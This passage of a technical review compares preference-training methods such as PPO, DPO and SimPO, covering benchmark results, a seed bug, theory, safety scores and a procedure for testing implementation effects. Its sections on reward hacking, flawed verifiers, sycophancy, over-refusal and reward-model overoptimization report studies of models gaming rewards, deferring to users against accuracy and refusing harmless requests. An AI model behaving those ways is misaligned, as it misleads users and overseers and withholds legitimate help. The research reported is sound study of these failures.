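| 3B, starting model | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SFT improves the 3B model by about 7 points under strict matching but makes it about 19 points worse under flexible extraction. Both measurements use the same responses, so the training seems to have taught the model the format while damaging its arithmetic or reasoning.

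At 7B, SimPO also ranks first only under strict extraction. Under flexible extraction it ranks fourth of the five methods, and DPO ranks first. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, which can happen when a model writes the answer in the right format and then keeps writing more numbers. Li attributes the reversal partly to this formatting advantage. At 1.5B, SimPO ranks last under both rules, so its poor result there does not depend on the scoring rule.

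### A seed that changed nothing

In Li's framework, the random seed never reached PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data and divides it among GPUs. The sampler used its default seed of 0, so every run used the same data in the same order. Nothing else varied between training runs of the offline methods, and DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

Li corrected the fault and reran five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO, which had scored 43.44% before, scored 36.85%, 38.06% and 41.09%. Both methods' original scores were higher than all of their new ones. The repeated result had looked precise, but for SimPO it was several points too high. The order of the five methods did not change.

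At 3B, two seeds of DPO scored 16.45% and 12.43%. KTO's single seed scored 15.31%, between the two, so the data do not show which method is better at that size.

At 7B, SFT, DPO and SimPO each have a spread of exactly zero over two seeds, and Li reports no reruns. SimPO's first place at that size therefore rests in effect on one run per method, and its lead over DPO is 26 problems out of 1,319.

The fault also affected the experiment with 20 variants. Twelve of them had the same final loss across all five seeds, and Li does not report rerunning the experiment with the corrected code. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should get identical scores, but the results table shows a spread above zero for every variant, so it is unclear what the significance tests measured.

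### Why DPO and RLHF can differ with perfect code

A gap between two methods can come from the methods themselves as well as from tuning and faults. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not establish such a gap for ordinary language models, because it depends on the reference model giving some response a probability of zero. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a gap can arise from limits on what the networks can represent. It evaluates a policy by the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward instead of a learned one. It first assumes unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with response pairs sampled from the reference model, and training that always finds the best solution. Under these assumptions, errors can arise only because a network is too small or too restricted to represent its target.

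| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF trains the policy on a flawed reward model, so the policy learns that model's errors. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. DPO avoids this source of error because it has no separate reward model.

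The bottom left case is less obvious, so consider a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 3, 0 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal policy gives the first response a probability of 91% and scores 2.00 on the objective. Suppose, however, that the policy has only one adjustable number, $\theta$. The policy multiplies the first response's probability by $e^{\theta}$ and the third's by $e^{-\theta}$, leaves the second's unchanged, and then rescales all three to sum to 1. It cannot favor the first response while giving the second and third equal probability.

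RLHF with a perfect reward model yields $\theta \approx 2.7$, which gives the first response a probability of 93% and scores 1.96. DPO yields $\theta \approx 1.2$, which gives it 71% and scores 1.80. DPO's $\theta$ is smaller because increasing it also raises the second response's implicit reward above the third's, and the preference data contain many pairs in which those two are tied. The tie has little effect on RLHF because both responses become rare. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO does not always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to follow the RLHF objective.

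They argue that this case is common because the policy's task is harder. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but the ideal policy has to choose each token according to how well the response is likely to turn out, which depends on what the reference model tends to write next. Suppose a good ending has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model reaches the good ending half the time after one first token and 1% of the time after another, the ideal policy assigns those tokens values of about 0.93 and 0.54.

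To test the predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) with three seeds and used another GPT-2 model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO beat RLHF. Freezing layers cleanly creates the theory's conditions, but it does not show which condition applies to a large model trained in the usual way.

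Shi and colleagues' second result concerns limited data. In a task with two-token responses, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of the learned reward is at most on the order of $k \log d / n$ for a reward model that exploits this sparsity, and at least on the order of $d/n$ for DPO. DPO's target loses the sparsity because it also includes the expected value of the next token. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the reward model's bound is about three times smaller, ignoring unknown constants. The paper cites measurements in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of features mattered.

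This advantage requires a training method that uses only a limited number of features, and finding the best set can take an impractical amount of computation. Penalizing the size of the weights instead is practical, but its guarantee is weaker, at $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, where $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ is larger than $d/n$, so the proof does not show that the practical method beats DPO. Ordinary reward model training uses neither method. The theorem also assumes that the correct weights for the second token are known, and it does not extend directly to longer responses.

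Shi and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging for RLHF. With between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model built from the GPT-2 SFT model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead was larger with fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues had also found that the reward model did better, at three sizes of Pythia. Shi and colleagues list three papers from 2025 and 2026, by Ackermann, Gopalan, Razin and their colleagues, that find that DPO estimates rewards imperfectly.

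Theory of this kind cannot replace a test of how each program trains. Two methods with equivalent objectives can still score differently after a short run at one learning rate, especially when one of them generates new answers as it trains. GRPO's 8.9-point lead at 1.5B therefore need not contradict the 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that GRPO and DPO are equivalent, though Li treats it as partly doing so.

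Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film review experiment to a weak reward model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs trained directly on the true reward, and the theory assumes that reinforcement learning always finds the best policy for its reward.

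## Safety measurements that change with the training recipe

A model's safety score depends on the training recipe, just as its chat or coding score does. A model can also get a perfect safety score by declining every request, so the score means little without a measure of helpfulness beside it.

### SafeRLHF under different recipes

Xu and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry labels each response as safe or unsafe, and records which is more helpful and which is safer. Xu and colleagues turned these labels into one preference per pair, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

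Two scoring models, published with the dataset and not used in training, evaluated the results. One provides the safety rate. The other scores helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's developers, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver. Training started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. "Extra SFT" in the table means further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses.

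| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1. Iterated DPO trains on newly labelled responses from the model itself, and in this experiment each new round also used the latest model as the reference. It reached a 99.7% safety rate after two rounds. PPO's lead over DPO in safety is 44 points, 28 points or slightly below zero, depending on the version of DPO. PPO is more helpful than every version of DPO in the table, but this lead disappears when the data changes.

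### How filtering can teach a model to refuse

Some SafeRLHF pairs contain two unsafe responses. The preferred one is only the less harmful of the two, but DPO still makes it more likely. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs, and then the pairs with two safe responses.

| Preference data | DPO safety | DPO helpfulness | PPO safety | PPO helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
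| Without unsafe-unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Without safe-safe pairs either | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

The first filter raised DPO's safety rate by nine points and lowered PPO's by seven, while both models became more helpful. Xu and colleagues suggest that filtering let the reward model make finer distinctions in helpfulness. PPO's drop in safety may have the same cause, since the preference depends on helpfulness in a larger share of the remaining pairs.

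After the second filter, every remaining pair has one safe and one unsafe response, and the safe one is always preferred. Nothing in the data rewards a useful answer over an empty one. Since a refusal is always safe, a policy that maximizes this reward can do well by refusing, and Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often declined to answer. Its helpfulness fell by almost 14 points, while its safety rose by 2.3. DPO lost about 5 points of helpfulness, perhaps because it learns from the dataset's own safe responses, some of which presumably answer the question, while PPO can search for whatever scores highest.

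On the fully filtered data, DPO beats PPO on both measures, though by less than a point in safety. Xu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show this, because its DPO figures (95.8% and −2.86) match the fully filtered run, while its PPO figures (99.5% and 1.69) match the unfiltered run without extra SFT, so the two methods also seem to have started from different models. PPO does look better overall on SafeRLHF, but the size of its lead depends as much on the data and the starting model as on the algorithm.

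### Chatbot Arena data and refusals

The matched comparison by Ivison and colleagues includes a safety score based on two benchmarks. ToxiGen tests for toxic text, and XSTest contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. The SFT model scored 91.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |
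| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers compare chatbot answers. Training on its votes lowered the model's safety score by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

They also report that PPO improves safety over DPO by 2.3 points on average. That average comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO leads by 12.1 points; on the other four datasets, PPO is 0.2 points behind on average. The experiment therefore shows that PPO lost less safety than DPO on the one dataset that reduced safety, not that PPO is safer in general. Weaker training doesn't fully explain PPO's smaller loss, because on that dataset PPO made 83% of DPO's gain in instruction following with only half of DPO's loss in safety.

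The harm from Chatbot Arena data is better supported, because it appears with both algorithms and with a second, larger set of votes from 2024, which lowered the safety score to 58.1 with DPO. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found the effect in other models. DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences reduced refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 points in a model whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 6.8 points in a matched model whose pretraining ended with safety-related text.

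The paper's further claim that the safety text protects refusals has weaker support. It rests on a gap of 2.3 points, and the two models ended with similar results at a lower DPO learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

When a policy trains against a learned reward model, the reward score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The classic study of this overoptimization, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements it required, so the study used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the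 results with the gold model.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and at about 148 the whole gain is gone. Choosing the best of $n$ samples gave a similar rise and fall, but with far less KL divergence than PPO needed. A KL divergence that is safe for one method can therefore be too large for another.

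Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, as ending the run sooner would have. They warn that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings.

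More recent work suggests that the method of applying the constraint does matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed $\beta$, a $\beta$ that shrinks during training, and reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The shrinking $\beta$ clearly beat the fixed one, and resets did best. Taking more steps between resets also gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, a kind of improvement that Gao and colleagues did not see from a penalty.

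Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. Win rates judged by GPT-4 stood in for the gold score. They rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted them well. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

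The hump shape is a sturdy result because it appears with PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling and several preference losses. The position of the peak is not, since it moves with the method, the model size and the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data with a 70-billion-weight gold model and Qwen3 proxies. The achievable gain grew roughly as

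$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Data are an expensive way to buy safety from overoptimization under this law. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the attainable gain by about 12%, ignoring constants. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting the reference policy, so they did not test whether PPO's details shift the curve.

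### Reward hacking in recent experiments

Few experiments published in 2025 and 2026 vary the optimizer, the KL coefficient or the learning rate and then measure reward hacking, sycophancy or refusal. Most vary the data or the starting model instead.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward without doing the task. It compares a policy that shares its weights across prompts with one that learns each prompt separately. With GRPO, sharing lowered the hacked fraction by about 10 percentage points at one end of the range of conditions and raised it by about 66 points at the other. The same reversal appeared with plain gradient descent in place of Adam, but at 0.07 on the experiment's control parameter instead of 0.27. Strengthening the penalty by raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed the benefit of sharing and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

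*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. Over 20 short rounds, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five seeds and in a second starting model trained on a different mixture of SFT examples. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on chance or on one starting point, but all the runs used the same GRPO settings.

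The starting model can still determine whether reward hacking appears at all. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. The other six were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) showed reward hacking. After that, all six learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them hacked in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. A lab that had tested only one of these six before fine-tuning could have concluded that this kind of training is safe.

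### Refusal and the length of training

There is mixed evidence on whether more safety training makes a model refuse too much. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied DPO with refusals as the preferred responses. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound toxic jumped with more than 2,000 training examples and exceeded 20% near 4,000, while Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's rate stayed stable even with the largest training sets. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which used different losses, found that over-refusal did not rise with more epochs and often fell.

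The choice of preference pairs can matter more than the length of the training run. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a standard method of selecting DPO pairs gave a safety score of 100%, but accuracy on a test of over-refusal dropped as low as 51.82%. The paper's own selection method did better, raising safe responses on WildChat, a set of real user conversations, from 85.95% to 94.22%, though its XSTest score fell from 91.84% to 80.67%.

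### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes it to comparison data that favour agreement. These data bias the reward, and training then amplifies the bias. Some measurements of actual training stages do not fit this account.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. OLMo-3-7B gave up its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. The preferred and rejected responses in OLMo's DPO data agreed with users about equally, so a simple preference for agreement does not explain OLMo's rise.

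The difference seems to come from the models that wrote the preference data. For half of OLMo's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gives in to users far more often. Training only on pairs from these two models gave a sycophancy rate of 38.1% in the paper's full results and 35% in its main text. Swapping the two models' roles cut the rate to 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu's data with the same two models, Tülu's rate rose to 27.0%.

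Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised OLMo's rate to between 32.4% and 44.5%, while plain SFT on the preferred responses raised it only to 21.3%. The evidence is therefore much stronger that students inherit sycophancy from the gap between their teachers than that DPO makes models sycophantic. However, all seven losses started from the same SFT model, and Blank and colleagues did not vary $\beta$ or the learning rate separately for each one. The rate also rose with the amount of data, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 33.0% with 100,000. Each run made one pass, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more updates.

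The result also depends on how the user's challenge is worded. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, OLMo gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so the increase disappeared. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families on three benchmarks and found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Between the same two Tülu checkpoints, the sycophancy score fell from 50.9% to 45.1% on a test with factual questions and rose from 84.8% to 92.0% on a test with opinions.

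*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong option in both a base model and a post-trained model. If the correct answer led by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the post-trained model, only the base model changes its answer.

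Separate measurements of the two behaviours in 13 checkpoints showed that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more so to credible sources. The tendency to drop a stated answer after a bare objection was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. The claim that post-training causes sycophancy can therefore be true of the second behaviour and false of the first in the same model.

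## How to test whether a result depends on its implementation

A result depends on its implementation if it changes when the code-level details change and the algorithms stay the same. A small team can test for this with the following procedure:

1. Reproduce a published learning curve before changing anything.
2. List every choice in the program by reading the code.
3. Run each method with and without the details that might matter.
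4. Give each method the same tuning budget.
5. Report scores from runs that played no part in the tuning, with an interval around each.
6. Repeat the main comparison in a second codebase.

### Starting from a published curve

If a team's version of PPO scores badly, the cause may be PPO itself or a mistake in the code. A mistake is much less likely if the code has first matched a published curve. The ICLR Blog Track guide recommends running the new program and a reference program with the same random seed and comparing them one quantity at a time, such as the sampled actions or the sum of the critic's predictions. The first mismatch shows roughly where the fault lies. This method uncovered a bug in the guide's own code.

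The two programs must also train for the same number of steps. For HalfCheetah, the guide lists a PPO score of 9,664 for RLlib and about 1,683 for CleanRL, but RLlib trained for 44 million steps and CleanRL for 2 million.

The Reddit summarization project is a convenient target for RLHF tests because Huang and colleagues released its code, models and training logs, and it needs no search for a learning rate. One new run is a poor check, because a fifth run of exactly the same program would fall outside the range of the four published ones 40% of the time. Three new runs of the same program would all score below those four only about 3% of the time, so that result would be evidence of a real difference.

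### Listing the choices from the code

The team follows one batch through the program, from the prompt to the weight update, and lists every operation. The list should include library defaults such as Adam's epsilon, which may not appear in the project's own files.

A configuration file is not a reliable substitute, because a setting in it may have no effect. In Li's framework, for example, the seed never reached the code that shuffled the data. You can catch this by changing each setting and checking that something else changes, such as the order of the data. Huang and colleagues noticed that in OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, each GPU process samples responses with its own seed but all of them shuffle the dataset with the same one, which looks like a bug.

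### Crossing the methods with the details

Engstrom and colleagues could trace most of PPO's lead over TRPO to the code because they ran both algorithms with and without the implementation details. Suppose method A scores 60 with some detail and 50 without it, while method B scores 57 and 55. A group that tested only with the detail would report that A wins by 3 points, but without it B wins by 5. The gap between the methods shifts by 8 points, and this shift, called the interaction, measures how much the comparison depends on the detail.

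Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If every score in the example has a standard error of 1 point, A's average lead has a standard error of 1 and the interaction has a standard error of 2. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average lead therefore takes four times as many runs.

Each on-off detail also doubles the number of combinations, so four details and a choice between two methods give 32. Half of these are enough to estimate all five effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more choices are small. To select that half, the team codes each option as +1 or −1, runs every combination of four of the choices, and sets the fifth to the product of their codes. Each option then appears in eight of the 16 runs.

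Some details exist in only one method. DPO has no critic, so a team can switch value clipping on and off only within PPO.

### Giving each method the same search

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend giving the proposed method and its baselines the same tuning budget. Engstrom and colleagues did not do this for their four algorithms. Eimer and colleagues varied up to 11 hyperparameters in PPO and two other algorithms on simple control, maze and robot tasks. A hyperparameter's worst value scored within one standard deviation of its best in only 7 of 126 cases.

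One or two hyperparameters mattered most on each task, but not always the same ones. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), the clip range on Pendulum and GAE's $\lambda$ on small mazes. Searching only over learning rates would therefore favour a method that is sensitive to the learning rate.

Testing every combination takes too many runs, since seven hyperparameters with three values each need 2,187. Random search tries a random sample of combinations instead. Eimer and colleagues also tested DEHB, a program that gives many settings a short trial and trains only the promising ones for longer. On three video games, DEHB used 64 runs and ranked slightly ahead of published settings that the original developers had found with 810 runs.

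Short trials are riskier when comparing preference methods, because DPO can reach its best score within a fraction of an epoch, whereas PPO may need many passes. Judging both early would favour DPO. The paper should report the number of trials, the range searched and the rule for choosing the winner. If the best value is at the edge of its range, the search was too narrow.

### Tuning on some seeds and reporting on others

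A hyperparameter search also selects settings that happen to suit the seeds it used. Eimer and colleagues measured this by tuning PPO on Acrobot and then running the chosen settings on new seeds. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better.

| Seeds used for tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
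| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB looked better than random search on the seeds used for tuning but was far worse on new ones. A paper that reported its own method on tuning seeds and its baselines on new seeds could therefore show a large lead that did not exist. Random search improved with three tuning seeds instead of one, but using more than three did not help further.

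Evaluating hyperparameters with many seeds does not make up for a search that used too few. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose hyperparameters on two of six tasks and then evaluated them with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more between experiments when the search used three seeds than when it used 100.

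Keeping tuning seeds separate from evaluation seeds takes one line of code. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to every tuning seed so that none is reused in evaluation. Language model experiments need the same separation for prompts, because a team that picks the best checkpoint on its test prompts is tuning on them.

### Intervals from a few runs

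Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how much reported scores depend on luck in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to imitate published experiments. The median score across games varied so much between subsets that even 50 runs per game left substantial uncertainty. Most papers had used three or five.

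The stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in an overall score when there are few runs per task. For each task, it draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, and then computes the overall score from the draws. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. In tests of the method, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per task and too narrow with three.

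Three runs are too few for a reliable bootstrap confidence interval. On a single task, the interval can't extend beyond the range of the original runs. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median 25% of the time, and the interval then misses it. With five runs, this happens 6% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. In RLHF, however, the worst runs may matter most. Two of the four PPO runs on the smallest Pythia model collapsed, and the interquartile mean would drop one of them. A team that reports the interquartile mean should also report how many runs failed.

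The rule for choosing which score to report can matter as much as the algorithm. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat the older DER partly because CURL's score involved a maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, DER scored far higher than CURL.

### How many comparisons a judge has to make

Chat models usually compete on win rates, so the number of prompts matters too. If method A wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons that do not end in a tie, the number of such comparisons needed to detect its lead 80% of the time, with a two-sided 5% test, is about

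$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

| Share of decisive comparisons that A wins | Decisive comparisons needed | Prompts needed if 28% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | about 1,090 |
| 58% | 305 | about 420 |
| 60% | 194 | about 270 |
| 65% | 85 | about 120 |

When Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO, PPO won 42 of 72 decisive comparisons, or 58%. If PPO's true win rate were 58%, a test with 72 decisive comparisons would detect its lead only about 27% of the time.

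More prompts reduce the error in comparing two particular models, but they do not show whether another training run would give the same result. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using all 305 comparisons on one pair of models gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Dividing them among three pairs from different seeds reduces the standard error to about 4 points, with no extra judging.

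### Testing many variants at once

A team that tests 19 variants against a baseline at the usual 5% threshold has a 62% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and no variant differs from the baseline. The Bonferroni correction, which Li used, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Li's conclusions would be the same with either method.

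The correction makes real differences harder to detect. Even without it, a test with five seeds per method detects a difference of 0.8 standard deviations only about 20% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 26 seeds per method, or roughly 50 with the correction.

A two-stage test uses fewer runs. The team screens all the variants with a few seeds, then retrains the baseline and the one or two most promising variants with new seeds. The correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover the retrained variants. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because the biggest gap in a screening of 19 variants is usually an overestimate.

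Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, partly because readers take a nonsignificant result as proof that there is no difference. Reporting a confidence interval for each difference avoids this mistake, but the intervals still need to be wider when a team picks the largest of many differences.

### Checks that expose silent faults

A faulty program often runs without errors and produces a plausible training curve. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests testing on small problems with known answers, and for the RLHF objective the answer can be calculated exactly. Suppose the reference model gives four responses equal probability, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the first response a probability of 71%. PPO should reach that value, and so should DPO if its preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry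 model. A program with the sign of the KL penalty reversed would push the probability towards 100%.

The ratio between new and old probabilities should be 1 for every token in the first minibatch of each update, because the policy has not changed yet. The ICLR Blog Track guide treats any other value as a bug. Dropout, a missing temperature or wrong position numbers would each move the ratio away from 1. The program should record the largest deviation, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. It should also repeat the check with the sampler's recorded probabilities, to catch a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

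DPO has an equivalent check. If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, the first loss must be $\log 2$, about 0.693, whatever the data.

The KL divergence between successive policies can show whether updates are too large. The guide reports values generally below 0.02 on games and robot tasks, and treats much higher values as a sign of a possible bug. That threshold does not transfer to language models. In the 2023 reproduction, PyTorch's version of Adam made oversized updates, but the KL divergence stayed far below 0.02, and only a comparison with a reference run revealed the problem.

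Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is 0.69 nats for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 nats when one of the two has a probability of 99%. PyTorch's guide recommends checking whether entropy falls too quickly, falls too slowly or changes drastically. A sudden drop in a language model's entropy may mean that the model has settled on one kind of answer.

Explained variance tests the critic. If $R$ is the return that the critic should predict and $V$ is its prediction, it is

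$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, one that always predicts the same number scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the returns are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the critic predicts 2, 2, 8 and 8, the score is $1 - 4/25 = 0.84$. Adding 100 to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so a team should also check the average error. The score can also fall when nearly every answer succeeds, because the returns then vary little.

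None of these numbers can replace reading the model's answers. Ranking by total reward alone would have put the two collapsed Pythia runs first. If a fault affects 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 will include at least one faulty response 92% of the time. The highest-scoring responses are also worth reading because they are where exploitation of the reward model is easiest to spot.

### Repeating the comparison in a second codebase

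Methods run in the same codebase share its faults. A second codebase is a better check if it has a different origin. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL both closely follow the last version of OpenAI's PPO, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated codebases.

The team should first run the same recorded batch through both implementations and compare the losses and gradients, then train every method in each implementation. The scores need not match, but the ranking of the methods should hold. If it reverses, the team can change half of the known differences in one implementation to match the other, see whether the ranking changes back, and repeat the search within the half responsible. With sixteen differences, this takes four rounds if only one is the cause, and longer if several interact.

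### What to keep when runs are expensive

Li's study of about 240 runs used 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705, or about $3 a run. At that price, testing 16 combinations at three learning rates, with three seeds per learning rate, would take 144 runs and cost about $420. With OpenAI's 2019 summarization code, at about $3,000 a run, the same 144 runs would cost more than $430,000.

Reading the code, solving the toy problem and replaying a recorded batch take very little time and compute, so a team should always do them. It can then run every combination of implementation details on a small model to find the ones that matter most, and train the large model with both methods, each with the most important detail on and off. This takes four runs of the large model, plus an equal search over learning rates for each method. The small model's results only suggest which details to test, because the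 ranking of methods can change with model size.

Repeated seeds are less important in the 16-run design, because each effect is already estimated by comparing eight runs with eight others. Full training in the second codebase can be cut first when money is short, as long as the replay test is kept.

### Is fair attribution worth the trouble?

Many practitioners only want the best recipe and don't need to know which part of it improves the results. To choose between two finished recipes, they can run both on their own model and data and keep the one that scores higher on held-out prompts. Li similarly defends using each variant's published defaults because practitioners often do the same. But that design measures the defaults and gives little evidence of what each method can achieve.

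Knowing which component produced a gain helps developers who change part of a method decide what to copy and what they can safely remove. A developer who read that PPO beats DPO at writing code, and switched to a PPO program without advantage normalization, could have ended up with a model that wrote worse code than before, as Xu and colleagues' baseline did.

### Reporting standards and AI agents

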